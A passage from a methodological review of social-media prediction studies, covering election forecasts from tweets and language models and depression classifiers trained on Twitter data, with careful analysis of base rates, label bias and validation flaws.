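| Election | Previous result repeated | Tweet count | Supervised sentiment |
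|---|---|---|---|
| Irish general election, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Dutch Senate election, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| French presidential runoff, 2012 | 4.70 | – | 3.26 |
| French legislative elections, first round, 2012 | 4.68 | – | 2.38 |

All four supervised estimates were closer to the outcome than the previous election's result was. But the Irish and Dutch researchers had also used polls from the same campaigns, and in the Dutch case a simple count of tweets did better. Ceron and colleagues' results are the most encouraging of the four. Gayo-Avello considered their errors comparable to those of polls, though slightly larger.

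The legislative result is stronger evidence than the presidential one. François Hollande won the runoff with 51.6% of the vote, so forecasting a tie would have been off by 1.6 points, half the error of the estimate from tweets. The legislative elections had many parties, so no equally simple forecast was available, and the method halved the benchmark's error. The method still overestimated the left-wing parties, which suggests that reading tweets more accurately had not removed the selection bias.

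Ceron and colleagues also tracked the popularity of Italian political leaders during 2011. Opinion of the leaders was more negative on Twitter than in the polls. The two measures were weakly correlated for some leaders and had no noticeable correlation for others. Gayo-Avello classes the French estimates, like all the others he reviewed in 2013, as analyses written after the vote.

### Average accuracy

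*Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2020) pooled the results of 74 published studies. It found that the accuracy of social media forecasts varied widely and was on average worse than that of traditional surveys. It also compared methods, including "structural" ones, which ignore tone and use features such as the number of mentions.

| Method | Average error (points) | Number of estimates |
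|---|---|---|
| Sentiment from word lists | 6.4 | 30 |
| Sentiment from machine learning | 3.6 | 74 |
| Structural features | 5.0 | 103 |
| Machine learning and structural features | 2.1 | 20 |

These figures support the view that trained classifiers do better than word lists, but the advantage is uncertain because researchers applied the methods to different elections, and some elections are easier to predict accurately than others. When Skoric and colleagues compared the methods by the share of variation explained, word lists did better than machine learning (69% against 41%). The file drawer effect probably makes all the averages look better than they should. Skoric and colleagues broke the results down by platform, type of outcome and political system, but not by whether the researchers had published their forecast before the vote.

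### Forecasts with language models

For *Converting the Twitter API into an Online Panel*, Cerina and Duch paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to assess the opinions of Twitter users. They then adjusted the results to represent likely voters in each state. Their report is dated 3 November 2020, the day of the presidential election.

A language model can do this work far more cheaply, but it may have been trained on the election results. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) warns that a model's apparent success with the 2020 election may come from memorizing the results, which appear throughout its training data. Researchers testing a method on a past election can avoid this by using a model whose training ended before the election, but they can still adjust their own method once they know the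 result.

Cerina avoided both problems in 2024. He processed the X posts with a version of GPT-4o trained on data up to October 2023, and he published five polls on GitHub and X during the campaign. The last poll used posts collected between 17 and 26 October. It picked the correct winner in 50 of 51 contests, and its state estimates had less bias than those of most established pollsters. These results are the best evidence so far against Huberty's conclusion that social media will probably never provide useful forecasts.

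Some of this accuracy may come from the 2020 results, which Cerina gave to GPT-4o and also used in the statistical model that turned its answers into state estimates. Measuring how much the posts contributed would require running the whole procedure without them and comparing the forecasts.

*Matching-LLM* (2024) made this kind of comparison for a language model that worked from survey respondents' profiles instead of posts. Its benchmark was the average of each state's results in 2016 and 2020. Combining the benchmark with the language model's answers changed which swing states the forecast got right, but not how many. *GA-S³* (2025), which describes a simulated social network, compares several simulations of 15 battleground states in 2024. The best got 13 right and another got ten. Only six states changed hands between 2020 and 2024, so repeating the 2020 results would have been right in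 at least nine of the 15. Both papers scored their forecasts after the vote, and *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) also looks back at the 2024 campaign.

Cerina's 50 correct contests are also weaker evidence than 50 independent successes would be, because errors in state forecasts tend to go in the same direction. Most states were never in doubt, and Donald Trump won all seven swing states, so a forecast that leaned slightly towards him everywhere would have got all seven right, while one that leaned slightly the other way could have missed most of them. Cerina's final poll gave Trump only a 65% chance of winning the election.

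## A questionnaire and a year of tweets: the 2013 depression classifier

Depression researchers have no equivalent of vote counts to check their predictions against. For *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (2013), De Choudhury, Gamon and two colleagues at Microsoft Research therefore asked Twitter users to fill in a depression questionnaire, then trained a classifier to tell from a year of their tweets who had scored high. They reported an accuracy of about 70% and wrote that the classifier could identify people at risk before their depression began.

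Chancellor and De Choudhury later cited the study as an example of strong construct validity because it started from clinical research on major depression and used an established questionnaire. De Choudhury is an author of both papers. A questionnaire is better ground truth than a hashtag, but it is less clear what the classifier learned to predict.

### Recruiting and labelling the users

In September and October 2012, the researchers paid U.S. workers on Mechanical Turk 90 cents each to complete two depression questionnaires, one of them the CES-D, and answer questions about their history of depression. Workers could also share their Twitter usernames. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under two minutes or whose scores on the two questionnaires disagreed.

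| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 1,583 |
| Shared a public Twitter account | 637 |
| Passed the quality checks | 554 |
| Met the conditions on depression history | 476 |

The usual CES-D threshold of 16 flags many people who are not depressed, so De Choudhury and colleagues used 22. This put 171 people (36%) in the depressed group and 305 in the comparison group. The meta-analysis *Screening for Depression in the General Population*, which covers 28 studies of the CES-D, also finds 16 too low and recommends 20.

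The proportion with high scores was large, but this seems to be common on Mechanical Turk. *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors* reports that workers were more than twice as likely to have depressive symptoms as people in a national sample. In *Freely Generated Word Responses Analyzed With Artificial Intelligence Predict Self-Reported Symptoms*, 37% of 411 workers scored above the threshold on another questionnaire, the PHQ-9.

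### From tweets to features

The 476 users had posted 2,157,992 tweets in the year that the researchers studied, an average of about 4,500 each. For every user and every day, the researchers calculated 43 measures:

- **Engagement:** the number of tweets, the proportions that were replies, retweets, links or questions, and an "insomnia index" that compared posting at night with posting during the day.
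- **Social network:** followers, accounts followed, and how closely connected the user's contacts were to one another.
- **Emotion:** positive and negative words from LIWC, and ratings of intensity and control from another dictionary, ANEW.
- **Linguistic style:** 22 LIWC categories, such as pronouns, articles and negations.
- **Depression language:** names of antidepressants, and words from a list of 1,000 that tended to occur with "depress" in mental health questions on Yahoo Answers.

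They then summarised each measure over the year in four numbers: its average, its variance, its entropy (a measure of how unpredictable it was) and its "momentum", which compares each day with the week before. Finally, they added each user's age, gender, education and income from the survey. (The paper gives the total as 188 features, though 43 measures with four numbers each and four survey answers make 176.)

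On average, the depressed group posted 38% fewer tweets than the other group and used 28% more negative emotion words and 68% more first-person pronouns. Its members had an average of 27 followers, compared with 45 in the other group, and posted more of their tweets late at night.

The researchers tried several kinds of classifier and got the best results from a support vector machine. They tested it by tenfold cross-validation, repeated 100 times. Labelling everyone "not depressed" would have been right for 64% of users.

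| Features used | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey demographics | 0.452 | 0.406 | 51.3% |
| Engagement | 0.542 | 0.439 | 55.3% |
| Social network | 0.627 | 0.495 | 61.2% |
| Emotion | 0.642 | 0.523 | 64.3% |
| Linguistic style | 0.683 | 0.576 | 68.4% |
| Depression language | 0.655 | 0.592 | 69.2% |
| All features | 0.705 | 0.614 | 71.2% |
| All, condensed into fewer variables | 0.742 | 0.629 | 72.4% |

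The best version of the classifier labeled about 345 of the 476 users correctly, 40 more than a rule that labels everyone "not depressed". It missed 37% of the depressed group. A version that used only emotion words was no more accurate than that rule. Words about depression and its treatment did better than any other single group of features. The words most typical of the depressed group included "medication", "prescribed", "therapy" and "40mg".

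### What the classifier predicted

Each CES-D score covered a single week in the autumn of 2012, but De Choudhury and colleagues took the depressed group's tweets from the year before each person's reported onset, which was between September 2011 and June 2012. If a user's depression began on 1 December 2011, the classifier would use tweets from December 2010 to November 2011, but the CES-D score used to label that user would cover a week about ten months after the last tweet. Rutter, Edinger and colleagues (2026) warn about the same mismatch in their own study, *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, which used a questionnaire about the previous two weeks to score a user's whole posting history.

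Users reported the date of onset from memory, and they had to have had at least two depressive episodes within the year. Reece and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*, point out that some of the tweets may therefore date from an earlier episode, or from after a doctor had diagnosed the user. They thought this especially likely because the names of antidepressants and words such as "diagnosis" and "hospitalization" helped to identify the depressed group. People who tweet the dose of their antidepressant have probably already seen a doctor, so a classifier that finds them is not giving an early warning.

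It is also unclear who was in the comparison group. The paper states that all 476 users reported a diagnosis of depression with an onset in the same ten months. If so, the classifier separated people who were still depressed, or depressed again, from people who had recovered. But 476 is 86% of the users who passed the quality checks, and the paper puts the yearly rate of major depressive episodes in North America at only 3–5% of men and 8–10% of women. The requirement of a diagnosis and onset date probably applied only to the depressed group. The paper describes the other 305 users as having "little or no signs of the condition", and they didn't need an onset date because their tweets came from the year before the survey.

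That difference in dates causes another problem. The depressed group's tweets all date from before July 2012, and some could be from as early as September 2010. The comparison group's tweets run from the autumn of 2011 to the autumn of 2012, so only the comparison group's tweets cover the London Olympics and most of the presidential campaign. Twitter was also growing quickly. The same user would probably have had fewer followers and been less active at the earlier dates, even if their mood had not changed, and the researchers attributed both of these differences to depression. Cross-validation cannot detect this problem, because the dates differ in the same way in the training and test data.

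Nobody knows how much of the classifier's accuracy came from using the date each person's depression began to choose which tweets to analyze. To test whether it could predict depression, researchers would have to apply it to people who were well and wait to see who became ill. They could not choose tweets the same way in that test, because there would be no onset date to count back from.

### The same classifier in the general population

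De Choudhury and colleagues imagined software that would give people a depression risk score and warn them if the score rose too high. Such a tool would mostly monitor people who are not depressed, so its precision would be lower than the 74% they measured in a sample where 36% were depressed. They did not calculate how much lower, but their published figures allow a rough estimate.

The calculation needs the specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the classifier does not flag. The paper does not report it, and its other figures imply two different values. A recall of 0.629 means that the classifier flagged about 108 of the 171 depressed users. If 74.2% of the people it flagged were depressed, it flagged about 145 people, 37 of them wrongly, and the specificity was 0.88. But if it classified 72.4% of all users correctly, it was right about only 237 of the 305 users without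 depression, and the specificity was 0.78.

The lower value may be the better one. If the two groups were the same size in testing, the precision and recall fit almost exactly with another figure in the paper, an accuracy of 70.4% for "predicting the positive class", and the specificity would be 0.78. But the paper does not mention balancing the groups, so this is a guess.

If *r* is the recall, *s* the specificity and *b* the base rate, then:

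**share of flagged people who are depressed = *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*))**

The yearly rates that the paper quotes for men and women average about 7%. Among 10,000 people, 700 would then be depressed, and the classifier would do as follows:

| | Specificity 0.88 | Specificity 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 440 | 440 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 1,116 | 2,046 |
| Share of flagged people who are depressed | 28% | 18% |

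Between 72% and 82% of the warnings would be false, and 260 depressed people would get no warning. The classifier would also be less accurate overall (86% or 77%) than predicting that nobody is depressed, which would be right 93% of the time. It would still be somewhat useful for screening, because the people it flagged would be 2.5 to 4 times as likely to be depressed as the general population. A clinic might accept the false warnings if the next step were a cheap and private follow-up.

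The calculation assumes that recall and specificity would be the same in the general population as on Mechanical Turk, and it treats a high CES-D score as depression. *The Reliability and Validity of the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale* reports a meta-analytic recall of 0.83 and specificity of 0.78 for the CES-D at a threshold of 20. With a base rate of 7%, only 22% of the people above that threshold would have major depression, so even a classifier that reproduced the questionnaire perfectly would be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

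The proportion is higher where depression is more common. *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale is an adequate screening instrument* compares scores with diagnostic interviews in adults with congenital heart disease. About 40% of the patients who scored 22 or more had major depression, and roughly another fifth had a different depressive disorder or an anxiety disorder.

Few researchers reported the figures needed for this kind of calculation. Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed 75 studies and found that they very rarely reported specificity. Northeastern University's *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media* describes another review, which found that many studies relied on accuracy alone even though one of the groups being classified was much larger than the other.

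### Japanese volunteers

In *Recognizing Depression from Twitter Activity* (2015), Tsugawa, Kikuchi and colleagues tested the approach on a different population, Japanese-speaking Twitter users. They put the CES-D on a website and advertised it from their own Twitter accounts. Participants received a "kokoro score" (*kokoro* means "heart") and could tweet it to their followers, which brought in more participants. Of 209 users, 81 (39%) scored 22 or more on the CES-D.

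The researchers took everyone's tweets from just before the questionnaire, which avoids the difference in dates. They did not claim to predict future depression. They left out pronouns because Japanese speakers often omit the subject of a sentence and have at least 21 ways of saying "I". Instead they used a *topic model*, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to estimate what each user wrote about.

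Their best classifier was right for 66% of users when it used up to 3,200 tweets from each. Labelling everyone "not depressed" would have been right for 61%. Accuracy rose to 69% when the classifier used only the last eight weeks of tweets, but it still missed more than half of the depressed users (a recall of 0.43). Of the users it labelled depressed, 64% were depressed, a share that would fall to about 17% in a population where 7% of people are depressed.

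Tsugawa and colleagues considered this comparable to the American result, though they acknowledged that their precision and recall were lower. A classifier that used the frequencies of 20,000 individual words found almost none of the depressed users, because with so many features and so few people it had fitted coincidences in the training data.

The result for the last eight weeks somewhat supports the idea that tweets reflect a user's current state. If the classifier had picked up only lasting traits, such as an interest in gloomy music, older tweets should have been just as useful. But the improvement from 66% to 69% amounts to about six people, and the researchers found the best period by trying many.

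Some of the differences between depressed and non-depressed users in the American sample did not reappear in Japan. There, both groups posted at almost the same times of day and replied to others about equally often. Tsugawa and colleagues could not tell whether culture or chance explained the discrepancy.

### A comparison with doctors

Reece and colleagues tested whether tweets could reveal depression before a diagnosis. They recruited 204 Mechanical Turk workers. Of these, 105 could give the date of their first depression diagnosis and scored at least 22 on the CES-D, and the other 99 had no history of depression. For the depressed group, the classifier used only tweets from before the first diagnosis. Of the 2,261 people who started the survey, 790 (35%) refused to share their Twitter history.

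This removes tweets about treatment after the diagnosis, but not tweets written during the illness. Reece and colleagues cite research in which more than half of patients had become depressed at least six months before their diagnosis. The classifier may therefore have detected existing depression, which could still be useful if it led to earlier treatment.

They compared the results with a meta-analysis of how well general practitioners recognise depression without a questionnaire.

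| | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 0.510 | 0.813 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, daily tweets | 0.518 | 0.958 | 0.852 |

Reece and colleagues concluded that their method had identified depression "earlier and more accurately" than trained health professionals. They also called the comparison informal, because the doctors had seen different people.

Part of the difference in precision comes from different base rates. In the studies of doctors, 21.9% of patients were depressed, while 31.4% of the classifier's cases came from depressed users. At the doctors' base rate, the classifier's precision would be about 78%. That is still far above 42%, so the comparison depends mainly on whether the specificity of 0.958 is believable.

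There is good reason to doubt it. The doctors assessed patients, while the classifier labeled single days of tweets. Reece and colleagues combined each user's tweets from one day into one case, which gave them 74,990 cases from 204 people. They trained the classifier on a random 70% of these cases and tested it on the rest, so nearly everyone in the test would also have had days in the training data, typically hundreds of them.

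Suppose one of the depressed users writes long tweets about baseball. The classifier can learn that days with long tweets and baseball words belong to the depressed group, and it will then label that user's test days correctly without having learned anything about depression. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* explains that a complex model can learn the link between a person's identity and diagnosis. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that a test should resemble the intended clinical use. A doctor would use the classifier on new patients, so the test should contain only people who were not in the training data. Reece and colleagues did not test it this way, so their results do not show how well the classifier would work on someone new.

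A separate analysis in the same paper is less open to this objection. The researchers used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each day belongs to one of two unobserved states and estimates which one, without using data on who was depressed. The state that looked more like depression became more common in the depressed group during the nine months before diagnosis, with a marked rise by three months before. It became less common three or four months after diagnosis. This is some evidence that the tweets changed with the illness. But the result is a group average, which can rise steadily even when individual users vary too much for anyone to predict their diagnoses.

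### One model and nine questionnaires

Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues ran a larger and stricter test in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (2022). They recruited 1,450 people, mostly through a site for online workers, and gave them nine questionnaires about different aspects of mental health. They analysed the 1,006 who passed an attention check and had enough tweets, at least half of them in English. They scored a year of each person's tweets, retweets and likes with LIWC and trained a model to predict the depression score. They reserved 30% of the people for the final test.

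The predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the actual depression scores and explained 2.5% of the variation. Knowing the prediction would reduce the typical error in guessing someone's score by only about 1%. A model with age and gender but scrambled text explained 3.9%, and using the real text raised this to 4.5%. The researchers checked in simulations that their sample was large enough to detect a correlation twice as strong.

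They then compared the depression model's predictions with the same people's scores on the other eight questionnaires. If the model had learned something specific to depression, it should have predicted depression best.

| Questionnaire | Variation explained by the depression model |
|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 4.1% |
| Schizotypy (unusual beliefs and perceptions) | 3.5% |
| Depression | 2.5% |
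| Social anxiety | 2.5% |
| Eating disorders | 1.1% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 1.1% |
| Apathy | 0.8% |
| Alcohol abuse, impulsivity | None |

The model did at least as well on anxiety and schizotypy as on depression, which suggests that it had learned something common to several conditions. The differences among the top four rows are too small, in a test on about 300 people, to show that it was mainly detecting anxiety.

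Psychologists have long regarded frequent use of the word "I" as a sign of depression. When Kelley and colleagues trained a separate model for each questionnaire, the models for eating disorders and generalised anxiety used first-person singular pronouns in almost every run, and the depression model used them in 66% of runs. After the researchers statistically removed the overlap between conditions, these pronouns were most closely associated with compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts.

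The overlap comes partly from the conditions themselves. Kelley and colleagues cite a finding that people with major depression are 8.2 times as likely as others to have generalised anxiety disorder, and all nine questionnaires were positively correlated in their sample. A measure based on such scores therefore could not separate the conditions cleanly, whether it used tweets or other data.

Whether this matters depends on what the classifier is for. Reece and colleagues had also trained a classifier for post-traumatic stress disorder, and found that the same two features, the happiness of the words and the length of the tweets, were the most important for both conditions. They considered the distinction "academic" for screening, since a flagged person would see a professional either way. Kelley and colleagues reply that specificity is crucial if the prediction will guide the choice of treatment.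 The screening argument is reasonable, but it supports describing these classifiers only as weak detectors of general distress, not as depression detectors.

### Explaining the weaker result

Kelley and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 2013 study directly. They selected the 476 users who had written the most, divided them into depressed and not depressed, and used the same type of classifier and the same cross-validation. Its accuracy was 59%, compared with 68% for the 2013 classifier that used linguistic style alone. Their figures imply that about half of these users were in the depressed group, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. In a population where 7% of people are depressed, about 10% of the people their classifier flagged would be depressed.

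Kelley and colleagues had fewer posts per person, about 2,300 in this subset compared with 4,500 in 2013. More text did help their main model, which explained 4.3% of the variation in depression scores among the quarter of users with the most data. They also used only LIWC categories, without the list of depression words. Both studies used tenfold cross-validation, so stricter testing cannot explain the gap in this comparison. The dates of the posts might explain it, because Kelley and colleagues took everyone's posts from the year before the survey, so their classifier could not benefit from a difference in dates between depressed and non-depressed users.

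The studies also had different results for how often depressed people tweet. De Choudhury and colleagues found that they tweeted less, Reece and colleagues found no significant difference, and Kelley and colleagues found that people with more severe symptoms tweeted slightly more. A classifier trained on one of these samples to treat low activity as a sign of depression would make systematic mistakes on another.

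Newer studies on other platforms have also found weak associations. In 2025, Rutter and colleagues studied 898 people aged 50 and over. On Bluesky, people who had ever been diagnosed with depression wrote slightly more negative posts than others (a correlation of −0.16). On Reddit, the link between current symptoms and negative posts was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

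Language models can do much better when people write about their symptoms. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, trained one on users' first week of conversation with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Its estimates for 422 new users correlated at 0.67 with their PHQ-9 scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.39 in the studies of Facebook posts and text messages that they cite. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from better text, but users of a mental health chatbot describe their mood and sleep at length, unlike most people on Twitter.

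The same study shows how much a high base rate raises precision. The model's precision was 91%, but 80% of the test users were above the PHQ-9 threshold, so flagging everyone would have achieved 80% precision. With the same recall (0.92) and specificity (0.64), the model's precision would be about 16% in a population where 7% were above the threshold.

Kelley and colleagues' result is weaker than is typical in published research. The meta-analysis *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* reports an average effect larger than the 0.37 correlation an earlier review found between people's online activity and their well-being. One reason may be that many researchers labeled users as depressed or not based on what they had posted.

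Kelley and colleagues tested how such labels affect accuracy. Among the same 1,006 people, they labelled as depressed anyone who had ever posted a word beginning with "depress", then removed the days on which those words appeared. A classifier trained on these labels was right 83.6% of the time, compared with 57% for a similar one trained on questionnaire scores. Only half of the people labelled as depressed had scored above the questionnaire's threshold for depression.

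## Public statements of diagnosis as labels

De Choudhury and colleagues had to recruit volunteers and give them a questionnaire, and ended up with 171 people in their depressed group. In *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014) labeled users without contacting them, by searching for tweets in which people had announced a diagnosis.

### Searching for "I was diagnosed with"

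The three researchers, from Johns Hopkins University, had a large collection of health-related tweets from 2008 to 2013. They searched it for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with" followed by depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or seasonal affective disorder. They then read the matching tweets and threw out jokes and quotations. In one rejected tweet, the writer's brother had "diagnosed" the writer with "seasonal ADHD".

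For each remaining user, they downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets and dropped anyone who had fewer than 25 tweets or wrote mostly in another language. The comparison group started as 10,000 randomly chosen users and went through the same filters.

| Group | Users found | Users kept | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 6,000 | 394 | 992,000 |
| Depression | 5,000 | 441 | 1.0 million |
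| PTSD | 477 | 244 | 573,000 |
| Seasonal affective disorder | 389 | 159 | 421,000 |
| Comparison | 10,000 | 5,728 | 13.7 million |

The researchers kept about half of the users who matched the search for PTSD, but only one in 15 of those who matched the search for bipolar disorder. People often use "bipolar" loosely to mean moody, which may explain some of the difference. For depression, the researchers had read only half of the matching statements and expected to find 800 to 900 users if they read the rest.

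The researchers measured each user's writing with LIWC and also recorded habits such as tweeting between midnight and 4 a.m. or mentioning exercise. The most useful features came from language models that were older and much simpler than today's. Such a model estimates how probable a piece of text is, based on the text it was trained on. The researchers trained one model on the tweets of diagnosed users and another on everyone else's, then classified each new tweet by which model gave it the higher probability. They built one pair of models using whole words and another using strings of up to five characters, which works better when words are misspelled.

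The researchers reported how many of the diagnosed users the combined classifier found if they allowed it to flag 10% or 20% of the comparison group by mistake:

| Condition | Recall with 10% false alarms | Recall with 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 64% | 82% |
| Depression | 48% | 68% |
| PTSD | 67% | 81% |
| Seasonal affective disorder | 42% | 65% |

About 7% of the users in the depression comparison had announced a diagnosis, which happens to be close to the yearly rate of depression in the population. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the classifier would flag 212 of those 441 users and 573 of the 5,728 others. Its precision would therefore be 27%, similar to the more favourable estimate for the 2013 classifier.

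Coppersmith and colleagues argued that their labels were sound because the depression group differed from the comparison group in the same ways as in questionnaire studies. The depression group used more first-person pronouns and more words for anger and negative emotion, but about the same number of positive words. This is some evidence for the labels, but people who tweet about their diagnosis probably also tweet about their feelings and their lives, so they would likely use more of these words than a random user even if they had since recovered.

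### The 2015 shared task

A shared task is a competition in which several research teams work on the same data. In *CLPsych 2015 Shared Task*, Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues (2015) describe one they organised for a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. They collected data from 477 users who had announced a diagnosis of depression and 396 who had announced one of PTSD, and paired each with a comparison user of the same estimated gender and a similar estimated age. The teams trained their programs on 1,146 users and submitted scores for 600 others whose labels they had not seen. No user was in both sets, so a program could not do well by recognising individuals, as it could in Reece and colleagues' test.

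The University of Maryland had the best results, using topic models. The organisers combined all 47 sets of scores from the four participating groups but could not improve on Maryland's. A team from the University of Minnesota, Duluth, also did better than chance with simple rules based on the words in the tweets. The best method depended on the measure of success, and the organisers concluded that none of the tasks had been solved.

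Half of the users in each comparison had the condition, which makes precision much higher than it would be in practice. A classifier with 48% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would have a precision of 83% in a balanced sample, but 27% in the larger sample from 2014. The organisers warned that each false alarm in their test might correspond to 7 to 15 in the general population.

They also removed the tweet in which each user had announced the diagnosis, because a program could otherwise have found the diagnosed users by repeating the original search. They left in other tweets that mentioned the condition, and acknowledged that these might influence some of the programs.

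### A cheap method that scales

The 2013 survey was not very expensive, since the payments came to about $8 for each person in the depressed group. But surveys require willing participants, and it is hard to find many with a rare condition. Researchers who search for statements of diagnosis can find more people by collecting more posts.

The datasets soon became much larger. Owen, Lynham and colleagues, in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, list RSDD, a 2017 Reddit dataset with 9,210 users who had stated a diagnosis of depression and 107,274 who had not. SMHD, from 2018, covers nine conditions and includes 14,139 users with depression and 1,331 with schizophrenia. Its makers identified the diagnoses automatically instead of reading each statement.

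Once one group has labelled a dataset, others can reuse it. Of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, nine took their labels from earlier research or shared tasks, often on the assumption that the labels were accurate. The review found that none of the 75 discussed which kind of label was appropriate, and that only 32 reported all five details another team would need to reproduce a model: the number of cases, the number of features, the algorithm, the validation method and the score.

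*Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* (Di Cara, 2023) reviewed 164 papers published up to 2021. The papers used 119 datasets that were described well enough to analyse. Only 16 of these had ground truth about the users' mental health, and researchers had built the other 103 by searching for keywords or phrases. Sixty-eight of the datasets had neither ground truth nor clinical advice on the labelling.

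### Who announces a diagnosis

One advantage of a statement of diagnosis over a questionnaire is that, if the statement is true, a clinician has examined the writer. A CES-D score shows only that someone reported having symptoms during one week. Coppersmith and colleagues could not verify the statements, but they thought it unlikely that many people would falsely claim a stigmatised illness.

They were more concerned about people who have an illness and never mention it. Those who announce a diagnosis may want support, want to reduce the stigma, or need to explain their behaviour to friends, and they may differ from other patients in many ways. The method also found few or no people with some conditions, such as Alzheimer's disease, because most people who have it don't use Twitter much.

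People who don't publicly disclose their illness end up in the comparison group. If 7% of the 5,728 comparison users in 2014 were depressed, that group included about 400 depressed people, almost as many as the 441 users labelled as depressed. Coppersmith and colleagues estimated that there were probably hundreds, and did not try to remove them.

A statement of diagnosis also may not show when the user was ill. A user who writes "I was diagnosed with depression at 17" may now be 30 and well. Researchers have tried to extract the dates. Owen and colleagues list one dataset, RSDD-Time, which records when 598 Reddit users were diagnosed and whether the condition was current. But most datasets give each user a single label for years of posts.

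### Talk about illness and signs of illness

A classifier learns whatever separates the labelled groups best, and for these groups that may be how openly people talk about mental health. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose researchers know how common two features are among three kinds of user:

| Feature | Depressed and open about it | Depressed and silent | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
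| Writes "mental health" | 60% | 15% | 10% |
| Often posts after 2 a.m. | 35% | 35% | 20% |

The researchers train a classifier to separate the first group from the third. It will rely mainly on the phrase "mental health", because the two groups differ by 50 points on it and by only 15 points on late posting. Flagging everyone who uses the phrase would be right for 75% of a balanced sample (60% of the depressed users and 90% of the others). If silent depressed users replaced the first group in that sample, the same rule would be right for only 52.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Flagging late posters instead would be right for 57.5%.

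Cross-validation would not reveal this, because the depressed users in the test set would also all be people who talk about their illness. Deleting the tweet that announces the diagnosis would not solve the problem either, because these users write many other tweets about their illness.

Even if researchers delete every post that contains words such as "depression" or "therapy", other differences remain between the depression and comparison groups. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) examined the tweets that most influenced a classifier trained on the 2015 shared task data. The depression group contained unusually many fan accounts, for example for the singers Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, because fans had been discussing the mental health of young celebrities. A classifier trained on these users could learn to treat a pop star's name as a sign of depression. The comparison group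 contained unusually many daily horoscopes, for no obvious clinical reason.

Harrigian and Dredze also noticed that the depression group tended to "overshare", writing about sex, drug use and family quarrels, which most people avoid discussing in public. They cite research finding that depressed people disclose less about their emotions than others do, but also research finding that depressed and anxious people overshare on social media. In either case, a model that looks for these subjects would miss depressed people who are more reserved. They warn that the task then becomes, in effect, topic classification.

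Some evidence suggests that the early models also picked up something closer to symptoms. Coppersmith and colleagues' depression model gave a high score to a tweet about how pain changes a person, and their PTSD model gave a high score to one about not wanting to get out of bed. Neither tweet mentions an illness. But this is only one example from each model, and many healthy people don't want to get out of bed.

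A possible remedy is to train only on what people wrote before they were diagnosed, when they had less reason to discuss the illness by name. *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data* tested this on a separate dataset labelled by a survey and reported an improvement. It also noted that models trained in the usual way tend to pick up direct discussion of mental health and miss subtler signs of depression.

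### The same users years later

Depression often comes in episodes. If a classifier detects the illness itself, it should do much worse on newer tweets from the same users, because many of those users will have recovered. Harrigian and Dredze checked this by tracing the accounts from the shared task. They found 444 of the 477 users in the depression group but only 172 of the 872 comparison users, for reasons that are not fully understood.

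They divided the tweets into three periods of three years and trained a separate classifier on each, after filtering out tweets with mental health keywords and the spurious material they had found. These are the AUCs:

| Trained on tweets from | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
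| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

An AUC of 0.71 is modest even for the original period, but it fell surprisingly little. A classifier trained on tweets from 2012 to 2015 still separated the two groups in 2018 to 2021 with an AUC of 0.69.

One of the researchers also read up to 30 tweets from each of 300 users, some of whom appeared in more than one period, and judged whether the tweets contained evidence of depression. These were the tweets that had most increased the classifier's estimate that the user was depressed, and this time they included explicit mentions of the illness.

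| Period | Depression group with evidence | Comparison group with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 76% | 18% |
| 2015–2018 | 46% | 20% |
| 2018–2021 | 39% | 13% |

The gap between the groups fell from 58 points to 27, but the classifiers separated them almost as well as before. This suggests that the classifiers relied partly on something more lasting than an episode of depression. Harrigian and Dredze suspect that it was personality, since irritable and anxious people are more prone to depression and remain recognisable when they are well. Many users also mentioned other conditions, such as obsessive-compulsive disorder, which may have persisted.

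The readings are too imprecise to settle the question. Two other people who judged some of the same tweets agreed only moderately with the first reader (0.44 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the fall would have happened even if nobody had recovered, because the 2015 researchers selected these users for having talked about their illness around that time. Thirty tweets are also a small part of what most of these users wrote.

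Harrigian and Dredze point out that the first figure also supports the method. Three quarters of the people who had announced a diagnosis showed some evidence of depression in their tweets at the time, and for 63% the evidence was strong. About 4% of the comparison group showed strong evidence, which confirms that the group contained some depressed people.

### A test on patients

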